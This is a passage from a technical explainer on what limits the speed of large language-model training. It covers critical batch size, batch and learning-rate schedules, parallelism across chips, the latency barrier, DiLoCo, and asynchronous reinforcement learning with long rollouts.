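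The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off near 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size has little effect. But the gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it didn't follow the same trend. This is strong evidence against using the noise scale to choose a batch size for language models trained with Adam. It doesn't refute the diminishing returns from larger batches, which Merrill and colleagues measured directly.

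The plateau fits less easily with a critical size that keeps growing with the data. A longer run spends more of its time at the plateau, so its average critical size rises toward the plateau but can't exceed it. Under the law of Zhang and colleagues, the critical size passes 17 million tokens when the dataset reaches roughly 5 trillion tokens. If the plateau is real and lasts, ten times the data beyond that point would take ten times the steps, not 3.4 times. The two studies define the critical size differently, so this crossing point is very rough. Merrill and colleagues say only that it's unclear whether their pattern would produce the square-root growth that others have found.

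A critical batch size that starts near zero and then rises suggests starting with small batches and doubling them as the critical size grows, a schedule called *batch size warmup*. Merrill and colleagues tested it by training the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens. The batch began at 1,024 documents and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They compared this run with two that kept the batch size fixed, and gave all three a final phase of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate fell to zero. The step counts below are calculated from the batch sizes.

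| Batch size (documents) | Gradient steps | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on question-answering tasks (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | about 157,000 | – | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | about 89,000 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | about 39,000 | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

Warmup saved 43% of the steps and ended with a slightly lower training loss than small batches. It is less clear whether warmup is necessary, because using the large batch from the beginning saved far more steps and raised the final loss by only 0.002, a fifth of the difference the researchers had treated as negligible when measuring the critical size. On the question-answering tasks, where lower is again better, small batches did best and the fixed large batch did worst. Each schedule was run only once, so some of these gaps could be chance. A developer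 in a hurry might reasonably use the large batch from the beginning.

McCandlish and colleagues had expected little benefit from changing the batch size during training. In their theory, the best batch size grows with the square root of the noise scale, and they predicted that adjusting it would make training a small image classifier about 4% more efficient than using the best fixed batch size. That figure covers the whole trade-off between steps and examples, whereas the 43% is a saving in steps compared with a batch that was smaller than necessary for most of the run.

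### Learning rates and batch schedules

The learning rate usually changes during training as well, and it also affects how much noise ends up in the finished model. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, analyze batch size and learning rate together. They start with a bound from convex optimization, which they find closely predicts the loss curves of real language models after an initial phase. In this bound, noise from early steps matters little because many later steps average it away, but noise from the last steps remains in the final parameters unless the learning rate is small by then.

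The best way to distribute a fixed number of examples over a fixed number of steps depends on the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate stays constant, the batch should grow towards the end, in proportion to 1/√(1 − t/T) at step t of T. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the falling rate already suppresses the noise late in the run, so a constant batch is best. Many developers hold the rate constant for most of the run and then reduce it linearly. If the constant part lasts 80% of the run, the batch should begin at 56% of its average size and rise to 167% by the time the reduction starts.

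Li and colleagues report that such schedules improve compute efficiency by 6 to 15% on models with up to 7 billion parameters, with both Adam-type and Muon optimizers. Their reason for growing the batch differs from Merrill and colleagues', since they assume that the ratio of noise to signal stays constant throughout the run. Both could be right, because the critical batch size can rise early in training and the final steps can still need extra averaging. But a gain of 6 to 15% doesn't much change how far batch size can shorten a run.

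### Critical and optimal batch size

The critical batch size is the largest batch that can be used to shorten training without wasting too much compute. The *optimal* batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, however long the run takes. In the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, the optimal batch is a single example, because every increase in batch size raises the number of examples needed. In practice, models trained with Adam do worse with very small batches than with moderate ones.

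Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that has room for both. It models the final loss as

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

where N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The total data is D = M × K. For a fixed D, a larger batch reduces the term with M but leaves fewer steps, which increases the term with K. The optimum is where the two effects balance. Fitted to 246 combinations of model size, data and batch size from a public collection of training runs, the formula gives an optimal batch of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. That is about 1.1 million tokens for a run on 100 billion.

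Under this formula, neither the optimal nor the critical batch size depends much on the size of the model, and both grow with the data, as Zhang and colleagues found for the critical size. The largest batch that wastes at most 5% of the compute is about four times the smallest. A developer who wants speed can therefore choose a batch near the top of that range with little extra compute, but beyond it, each further reduction in steps takes more extra compute.

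The rate of growth is less certain. Schaipp lists published laws for the optimal batch size with exponents from 0.383 to 0.688. For ten times the data, the lowest exponent implies 4.1 times as many steps and the highest implies 2.1 times as many. Schaipp's own formula for the loss is inaccurate for the smallest and largest datasets in the collection. On one set of runs, the fitted value of E₀, the loss that remains with unlimited resources, is practically zero. This would mean that a perfect model could predict every next token with certainty, which isn't true of human language.

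Some of the disadvantage of tiny batches may also come from poor tuning. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, and Zhang and colleagues found that small batches train much better if this average covers more steps than usual. With that adjustment, increasing the batch size from 64 to about 1,000 sequences reduced the number of steps almost proportionally, so batches in that range needed nearly the same amount of data.

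### Better optimizers move the limit

S_min, the number of steps needed with exact gradients, depends on the optimizer. Suppose the loss is a valley that curves 100 times more sharply across its width than along its length. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough not to bounce between the walls, so the remaining distance along the valley shrinks by only about 1% per step. Reducing that distance by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 steps, even with an exact gradient. *Momentum*, which adds a share of the previous updates to each new one, reduces this to a few dozen. An optimizer that used the exact curvature in both directions could rescale its update and reach the bottom in one step.

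These improvements help most when the gradient is accurate. With a tiny batch, noise makes the step's direction mostly random, so improving the step achieves little. A better optimizer can therefore reduce S_min a lot while leaving E_min about the same, which raises the critical batch size, E_min/S_min. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a 151-million-parameter model. At a batch of 64 sequences, momentum made little difference to the number of steps, but the difference grew with each doubling of the batch. They report that Shallue and colleagues had earlier found the same for SGD.

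Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, goes further in this direction. It treats the update to each table of parameters as a matrix and adjusts it so that all directions in the matrix change by about the same amount, which keeps a few from dominating. Schaipp cites a 2025 study by the company Essential AI which found that Muon allows larger batches, and notes that no one has yet tested how a change of optimizer would affect the new scaling law. The critical sizes that Zhang and Merrill measured are therefore limits for training with Adam, and a developer who switches optimizers may be able to use more chips to train faster.

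How far larger batches can reduce the number of steps matters most for the largest runs, where there is also a minimum time per step. Reinforcement learning forms its batches from rollouts, which add their own delays.

### Lower bounds from convex optimization

Theorists have studied whether an optimizer with enough parallel gradients could avoid the long sequence of steps altogether, at least for *convex* functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false valleys to get stuck in. In their model, an algorithm can get information about the function only by querying its value and gradient at points the algorithm chooses. In each round it can query a huge number of points at once, but it has to choose them all before receiving any of that round's results.

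This setting gives the algorithm more information than a large batch, which only improves the estimate of the gradient at one point. In each round, the algorithm gets exact gradients at as many different points as it needs, provided the number is at most polynomial in the number of parameters, d. Nemirovski showed in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (1994) that for some functions the number of rounds must still grow roughly as the cube root of d. Balkanski and Singer reached a similar result in *Parallelization Does Not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018): in the worst case, for up to about d^(1/3) rounds, no parallel algorithm converges at a better rate than one that uses a single gradient per round. Bubeck and colleagues, in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019), extended the range to about √d rounds, beyond which parallel queries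 do help.

The proofs use functions such as the maximum of many sloping planes, each tilted in a random direction unknown to the algorithm. At any point, only the highest plane determines the value and the gradient, so the other directions stay hidden. The algorithm must learn the directions one after another, because each plane becomes the highest only after the algorithm has moved down the planes before it.

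Guessing doesn't help, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. With a million dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.001, on a scale where 1 means they coincide. The best of a trillion guesses would overlap by only about 0.007. So the algorithm is likely to find just one new direction per round, however many points it tries.

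Other convex functions can be minimized after a single round of gradients. If the function is quadratic, the gradients at d + 1 suitably chosen points are enough to calculate the minimum directly. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this would take 7 billion gradients and the impossibly large matrix of derivatives from the discussion of Newton's method above, but all the gradients could be computed in the same round. The bounds therefore describe the worst functions in a class, and a neural network's loss may not be one of them.

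The bounds still hold without the assumption of convexity, since a wider class of functions still contains the hard ones. But they are less relevant to a developer training one particular network on particular data, which may not be a hard case. The theorems also cover only algorithms that use the loss's values and gradients, while a developer has the full program that computes the loss and could in principle use its structure. No one has shown that this could greatly reduce the number of steps for realistic networks, but the theorems don't rule it out.

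The theorems also apply only to a limited number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound of Bubeck and colleagues covers about 32,000 rounds for a model with a billion parameters. The OLMo run with the largest fixed batch took about 39,000 steps, so the theorem would not show that it needed all of them, even if its loss were as hard to minimize as the functions in the proofs.

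## Spreading one training run over many chips

Once a developer has chosen a batch size, thousands of chips have to share the work of each gradient step and exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe four ways to divide the work. Data parallelism divides the batch, tensor parallelism divides the width of each layer, pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers, and expert parallelism divides the separate sub-networks that some models have within a layer. They argue that this list is complete because a single matrix multiplication can be split only along the batch or along the rows or columns of its parameter matrix, and the only other option is to give different multiplications to different chips.

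### Data parallelism and all-reduce

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. Before the step can end, all the copies need the same total gradient, or their weights would diverge. The chips get this total through an *all-reduce*, an exchange that sums their gradients and gives each chip the result.

Suppose four chips each hold a gradient of four numbers. The first number is 1 on chip A, 2 on B, 3 on C and 4 on D. A sends its 1 to B, B adds 2 and sends 3 to C, C adds 3 and sends 6 to D, and D adds 4 to get the total of 10. Three more messages carry the 10 to A, B and C. The other three numbers travel round the ring the same way, starting from B, C and D, so every chip sends and receives in every round. After six rounds each chip has received six numbers, 1.5 times the length of its own list. With N chips, each chip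 receives 2(N − 1)/N times the length of its list, which is less than 2 however large N gets.

Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, gives the time as

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × M/B + 2(N − 1)α

where M is the size of the gradient, B is the bandwidth of each link and α is the delay of a single message. Take a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,024 chips, links of 50 gigabytes per second and a delay of one microsecond. The bandwidth term is 0.8 seconds and the delay term is 2 milliseconds.

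Adding chips hardly changes the bandwidth term. If the batch stays the same size, doubling the chips halves the time each one spends computing, but the bandwidth term stays at 0.8 seconds. All the chips also have to wait for the slowest one at the end of every step.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, each entry of the result was a sum of 4,096 products. Four chips can each compute 1,024 of the products for every entry, but each chip then has only a partial sum for that entry. The chips must perform an all-reduce over all 17 million entries before the next multiplication can begin.

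Tensor parallelism requires an exchange at nearly every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, while data parallelism needs one per training step. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a *node*, a server whose GPUs (often eight) have fast direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Even with these links, a small all-reduce takes around 10 microseconds, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

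### Pipeline bubbles

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, called a *stage*, and passes its output to the next group. The messages are small and go to only one recipient. But a later stage is idle until the earlier ones have finished. If the whole batch went through four stages in one piece, each stage would be idle three-quarters of the time.

The usual remedy is to cut the batch into *microbatches* and send them through one behind another. With four stages and four microbatches, a to d, the forward pass looks like this:

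| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | a | b | c | d | – | – | – |
| Stage 2 | – | a | b | c | d | – | – |
| Stage 3 | – | – | a | b | c | d | – |
| Stage 4 | – | – | – | a | b | c | d |

Each stage works for four slots out of seven, so it is idle 43% of the time. The backward pass is the mirror image. Engineers call the idle slots the *pipeline bubble*, and with S stages and m microbatches its share of the time is

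(S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)

Using 32 microbatches instead of four shrinks the bubble to 9%. But smaller microbatches mean smaller matrix products, and the chip has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each microbatch.

Two refinements shrink the bubble. *Interleaving* gives each group several separate slices of the model, so every microbatch passes through each group more than once. With two slices each, the bubble in the example falls from 43% to 27%, but the groups must exchange more messages. A *zero-bubble* schedule splits the backward pass in two. Each stage first computes the gradient with respect to its inputs, which the stage before it needs, and leaves the gradient with respect to its parameters for an idle slot. This removes the bubble if there are at least 2S − 1 microbatches, but takes roughly twice the memory.

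Each microbatch still passes through every layer in order, so none of this gets it through the model any sooner. Pipelining only lets other microbatches start before it finishes.

### Expert parallelism

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces part of each layer with many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small *router* picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, where each token uses four. Different chips can hold different experts, but each token's data then has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at every such layer.

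If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips holding the others finish early and wait. Developers add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven loads, but Tao and colleagues found that the router can learn to lower this penalty while the loads become more uneven.

They also tested running communication at the same time as computation, which is the standard way to hide communication time. In some cases this slowed the computation by more time than it saved, because both compete for the same chip. A developer therefore can't assume that the exchanges in the table below add no time when they overlap with computation.

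| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange | What they wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples in the batch | Gradients, once per step | The slowest copy of the model |
| Tensor | Rows and columns of parameter tables | Partial sums, at nearly every layer | An all-reduce before the next multiplication |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Layer outputs, between neighbouring stages | Earlier stages on the way forward, later ones on the way back |
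| Expert | Alternative sub-networks in a layer | Each token's data, to its experts and back | The busiest expert |

Large runs combine these methods because splitting the work in several ways needs less communication than splitting it very finely in one way. If network traffic were the only consideration, a dense model (one without experts) on 16 times as many chips should use four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much each of data and pipeline parallelism.

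### Where utilization starts to fall

One chip's share of a matrix multiplication can be drawn as a cube with sides of length d. The chip performs d³ multiplications, but the numbers it has to move lie on the cube's faces, so they grow only with d². If eight times as many chips share the same work, each cube has sides half as long, with an eighth of the arithmetic and a quarter of the data, so the data moved per multiplication doubles. Smaller matrices also require more data per multiplication within a single chip. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so 8-bit square matrices much smaller than 900 on a side leave its arithmetic units idle while data moves.

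Bigger models have bigger matrices, which makes up for some of this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled training runs to find out whether it makes up for enough. They assume that a run lasts three months, that a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and that the batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. With ten times the compute, a run then has about 3.2 times the tokens but a batch only 1.5 times as large. It needs more than twice as many steps in the same three months, so each step has to finish in less than half the time while ten times as many chips share the run.

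The limit here is the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, that happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s. The limit is higher on the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia tripled a node's arithmetic rate between the A100 and the H100 but only doubled its network bandwidth.

Runs beyond this point are wasteful but possible. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization might fall in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of GPUs. Sixteen times as many GPUs would then run at half the utilization and still do eight times as much work per second.

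### The latency barrier

Latency limits how much extra chips can speed up training, because a step can't be shorter than the total delay along its longest chain of dependent operations. In ordinary training, each gradient step depends on the one before it, and the layers within a step must be computed in order. Every step goes forward through all the layers and back, so the serial length of the run grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of layers. The rest of the work in a step can be split among more chips, so it adds little to that length.

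Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications in a row. A step then has 4L multiplications in sequence for L layers, two per layer forwards and two backwards. If each takes at least t_L, then

training time ≥ (tokens / batch size) × 4L × t_L

They take t_L to be 9 microseconds. About half of that is the A100's 4.5-microsecond minimum for a matrix multiplication, and the rest allows for the network. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives a total of

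6 × (4.3 × 10¹⁴) × (8.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

No three-month run can be larger than this under the baseline assumptions, even with unlimited chips. The limit is lower if the chips must be kept busy, because an efficient pipeline needs many microbatches. Each chip then does about 12L multiplications per step, so a step takes three times as long. The largest efficient run has a third of the parameters and tokens, and therefore a ninth of the compute, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Because compute depends on the squares of the batch size, the time per multiplication and the number of layers, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust these figures only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

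The same formula shows how much adding chips could shorten a smaller run. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same batch size and number of layers, this takes 5 million steps of 3.6 milliseconds each, or five hours. Utilization would fall long before the run became that short. In their bandwidth formula, the efficient size of a run grows with the square of its duration, so a limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for three months implies that this run could be compressed to about a week. A developer could therefore finish it in a week instead of three months, with little waste, by using roughly 13 times as many chips. To approach five hours, the developer would have to accept very low utilization.

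### Ways around the limits

Larger batches are the most effective remedy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tested a scaling law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. This increased the amount of training compute at which utilization falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they call the assumption rather optimistic.

The obstacle is the critical batch size, and later measurements of it are mixed. If data grows with the square root of compute, the law that Zhang and colleagues fitted implies that the critical batch size grows with about the 0.235th power of compute, an exponent between those of the baseline and DeepSeek's law. The plateau that Merrill and colleagues saw at 17 million tokens would make it harder to spread a run over more chips. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes pretraining experiments whose batches ramped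 up to 50 and 75 million tokens. Models trained with Muon kept improving with larger batches, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did not.

A batch of 50 million tokens is 12.5 times the 4 million in the worked case. It would raise the latency barrier by less than the roughly 150-fold that this ratio alone implies, because the baseline already includes larger batches for larger runs. The fixed figures of 4 million tokens and 100 layers stand for a batch size and a depth that both grow with the run, at about the same rate.

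A wider, shallower model with the same number of parameters has fewer layers to compute in sequence, and halving the layers quadruples the barrier. But nobody knows how much quality this would sacrifice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on the question, so they used the shapes of the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, where the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. According to the formula for the barrier, adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model lowers the barrier unless it also lets the batch size grow faster than the square root of the number of experts.

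Faster links help only if both bandwidth and latency improve:

| Hypothetical change to an H100 cluster | Compute at which utilization falls, dense models |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink bandwidth between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

A tenfold cut in delays may be the most that technology like today's allows. A multiplication and its data exchange would then take less than a microsecond, only several times longer than a chip takes to read from its own memory.

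### How far away the limits are

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in 2024, the largest training run was about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record was growing 4.2-fold a year. They expected the largest run to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years and the latency barrier in about seven. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 are around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the size at which H100 clusters lose efficiency. That figure is a projection of the trend, not an estimate for any actual run.

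Tao and colleagues trained a 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 512 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs and measured 858 trillion useful FLOP per second on each. At that rate, a three-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1.5 million GPUs, and a run at the latency barrier would need billions. Each B300 node still had eight GPUs joined by NVLink, with slower InfiniBand connections to other nodes, so bandwidth still dropped between nodes.

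Cost probably limits the size of a training run before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 chip rental prices.

Their model also leaves out hardware failures, which matter much sooner. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means one failure every 26 seconds on average. In ordinary data-parallel training, one broken chip stops all the others, and the simulated cluster did useful work only 27% of the time. Dropping the affected chips and continuing with the rest raised this to only 58%, because the whole cluster still has to pause while it is rearranged.

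### Synchronizing less often

Both the bandwidth problem and the failure problem ease if the chips don't have to synchronize after every step. In *local SGD*, several copies of the model, or *replicas*, train separately for multiple steps and then average their parameters. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, adapts this method to language models. Each replica can train across a whole data center, using ordinary data parallelism within it.

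An *inner step* is a normal gradient step that one replica takes on its own share of the data. After H inner steps, each replica calculates the change in its parameters since the last exchange. An all-reduce averages these changes, and an *outer step* applies the average to the shared model as if it were a gradient. All replicas then continue from the updated model.

Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0 and two replicas move it to 4.6 and 4.8. These are decreases of 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 4.7. DiLoCo's outer step also uses momentum, which greatly improves the final model.

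*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates how much bandwidth this saves. Training a model with 10 billion parameters and a step time of 0.8 seconds needs links of about 105 gigabits per second between sites to spend half the time computing. With an exchange every 100 steps, it needs only 1.4 gigabits per second. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo also lowers the peak load by sending fragments of the model at different times. *AutoLoCo* (2026) lets the number of inner steps vary during the run.

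Charles and colleagues also measured the effect on quality. They trained models with up to 2.4 billion parameters at many settings and used those runs to predict good settings for larger models. They exchanged results every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from data-parallel training on the same number of tokens, so negative figures are better.

| Replicas | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
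|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not run |

Using more replicas gives worse results, but the penalty shrinks as models grow. For four replicas, it seems to have stopped shrinking by 10 billion parameters, although the largest models used predicted settings, which may not have been the best ones. DiLoCo with a single replica beats ordinary training, even though it has no other replicas to exchange results with and saves no communication. So part of DiLoCo's success comes from the outer momentum rather than from training replicas separately.

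With many replicas, the penalty becomes the main problem. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) studied 8 to 96 replicas that divide a fixed batch between them, so each works with a small and noisy share. They point out that the results can differ from data-parallel training after a single step, before the replicas have drifted apart. Suppose three replicas calculate gradients of +5, −1 and −1 for one parameter, and the optimizer uses only the sign. Data-parallel training averages the gradients first, gets +1 and moves the parameter down. The replicas apply the optimizer before averaging, and two of the three move the parameter up. Optimizers that spread the noise evenly over all directions had up to 6% less degradation than existing methods at 96 replicas. For plain SGD, *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds that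 several workers produce more noise than one at the same total batch size, so in theory there is no reason to train separate replicas when communication isn't a constraint.

Standard DiLoCo still makes every replica wait for the slowest one at each exchange. The Google team's version removes this wait by having a central program collect updates from whichever replicas are ready, while the others catch up later. With eight replicas, the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips did useful work 88% of the time. With the same failure rate, a 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 for data-parallel training. The real training runs used only thousands of chips.

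Not waiting can make the model worse, however. In a test with eight replicas of different speeds, waiting for all of them left the chips idle 16% of the time. When the program accepted any single update at once, there was no idle time, but the average score on vision tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Allowing a short grace period for other replicas to send their updates raised the score to 37.0, still with no idle time.

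### Why the chain of updates remains

Suppose the replicas in a 90,000-step run exchange results every 30 steps and start the next 30 from the outcome. This cuts the number of exchanges from 90,000 to 3,000, but each replica still makes 90,000 updates one after another, and each update still goes through all the layers and back. The number of steps and the number of layers in the formula for the latency barrier therefore stay the same. So does t_L, which comes from delays inside a chip and between neighbouring chips in one replica.

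DiLoCo can shorten the chain of sequential steps only by making larger batches useful. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works much better with large batches than ordinary training does. According to their fitted scaling laws, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about twice as large with one DiLoCo replica as with data-parallel training, and about three times as large with two replicas. Training on a fixed number of tokens would then take about half or a third as many steps.

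The Google team used this in an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model. Training began with four replicas and used 16 for half of the total computation, as if chips elsewhere had become free overnight. It took 62% of the original time, about the best possible with that much extra hardware, and the benchmark scores hardly changed. Data-parallel training with the same extra chips took 80%, because it lost time copying the model to new sites and exchanging gradients between them. DiLoCo saved time by processing four times as many tokens per step while the extra chips were available, so the saving depends on being able to enlarge the batch that much without hurting the model.

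## Reinforcement learning with long attempts

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on text it has generated. The model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, a program scores them, and a gradient step makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts. A complete attempt, called a *rollout*, may include calls to tools, such as a search engine or a test suite, as well as the model's own tokens.

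GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares several rollouts on the same task. Suppose a model tries a maths problem 16 times and solves it four times, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 have the same score, every weight is zero and the problem adds nothing to the gradient.

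### The duration of a rollout

The rollouts in a round don't depend on one another, so with enough chips they can all run at once. But each token within a rollout has to wait for the one before, and the model often can't continue until a tool returns its result. If every round starts with the model from the previous round, then

training time ≥ number of updates × duration of a rollout

With ten-minute rollouts, 500 updates take at least 5,000 minutes, or 3.5 days. With eight-hour rollouts, they take at least 4,000 hours, or 167 days. Adding chips doesn't shorten either minimum. At 50 tokens per second, ten minutes is enough for about 30,000 tokens and eight hours for 1.4 million.

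Some runs need far more than 500 updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates. That many updates would take at least 51 days with ten-minute rollouts and almost seven years with eight-hour ones. Larger batches may reduce the number of updates needed, but only up to the critical batch size. For comparison, a pretraining step in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example could take as little as 3.6 milliseconds.

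### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Rollouts vary in length, and a synchronous system can't update the model until the longest one in the batch has finished. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system built to avoid this wait. A slide from the *AReaL* presentation gives the example of a batch of ten-minute rollouts and a single two-hour one. In a synchronous system, a chip that finishes after ten minutes sits idle for the other 110 minutes.

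The numbers on the slide are illustrative, but large batches make such delays likely. If one rollout in a thousand takes two hours, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these, and a batch of 4,000 has a 98% chance. So a larger batch adds parallel work but can also make each round longer.

Extra chips do little to shorten the wait. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measured how many tokens per second an H100 produces with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its output rises almost in proportion to the number of rollouts it runs at once, up to about 128, so below that number, spreading the same rollouts over twice as many GPUs hardly speeds them up. Towards the end of a round, when only a few long rollouts remain, every GPU is inefficient.

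### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In asynchronous training, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model whenever they have a full batch. The chips don't wait for the slowest rollout, but a rollout may come from an older version of the model than the one it helps to update. The rollout's *lag* is the number of updates between the two versions.

AReaL caps the lag by delaying new rollouts that would exceed the cap. With a maximum lag of k, at most k + 1 updates can happen in the time one rollout takes, so the minimum training time falls by a factor of k + 1. The table shows this minimum for 500 updates, assuming the updates themselves take no time.

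| Maximum lag | Rollouts in sequence | Minimum with ten-minute rollouts | Minimum with eight-hour rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 500 | 3.5 days | 167 days |
| 1 | 250 | 1.7 days | 83 days |
| 8 | 56 | 9 hours | 19 days |
| 256 | 2 | 20 minutes | 16 hours |

Fu and colleagues compared their system with a synchronous version on the same number of GPUs. They allowed a lag of up to 8 for maths and 4 for programming.

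| Model and task | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speedup | Scores (synchronous, asynchronous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.8 | 42.0, 42.2 |
| 7 billion, maths | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.3 | 63.0, 63.1 |
| 14 billion, programming | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.2 | 56.7, 58.1 |
| 32 billion, programming | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.6 | 61.2, 61.0 |

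The speedup over verl, a faster synchronous system, was between 1.5 and 2.3, though verl's training times were estimated from its throughput. These gains come from keeping a fixed number of chips busy and are much smaller than the ninefold reduction that a lag of 8 allows in theory. The rollouts were at most about 32,000 tokens long, so the experiments are much closer to the ten-minute case than to the eight-hour one.

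### Updating the model in the middle of a rollout

AReaL and PipelineRL also interrupt rollouts to load new parameters. The chips then continue the same text, so an older model generates the beginning of a long rollout and a newer one the end. In AReaL, this raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Piché and colleagues used PipelineRL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training that generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at a time, though they partly estimated conventional training's speed instead of running it at full scale. The oldest tokens in PipelineRL's training data lagged the current model by more than 50,000 rollouts, or about 49 updates. But most tokens were much newer, and overall the data matched the current model about as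 well as in conventional training with 8 updates per batch of rollouts.

Extra chips increase the lag in this system because they make updates more frequent, so a rollout of the same length spans more updates. Piché and colleagues expect that with abundant hardware, the speed of learning will depend on how fast a model can generate a rollout and how long its environment takes to respond.

One way to limit the lag is to discard old rollouts. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a large training run that updated the model during generation and discarded any rollout spanning too many versions. Long rollouts are the most likely to exceed such a limit. In data from *DORA* (2026), another asynchronous system, responses that were one update old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh ones. The older responses were also correct slightly less often, but this difference disappeared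 among problems of similar difficulty. A strict age limit could therefore remove many attempts at hard problems.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) proposes a filter that separates the lag from generating a rollout from the lag while it waits in the queue. The filter penalizes waiting in full but reduces the penalty for generation if the model has changed little in the meantime. On maths problems, this gave better results than using every rollout and kept most of the time savings.

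### How outdated the data can be

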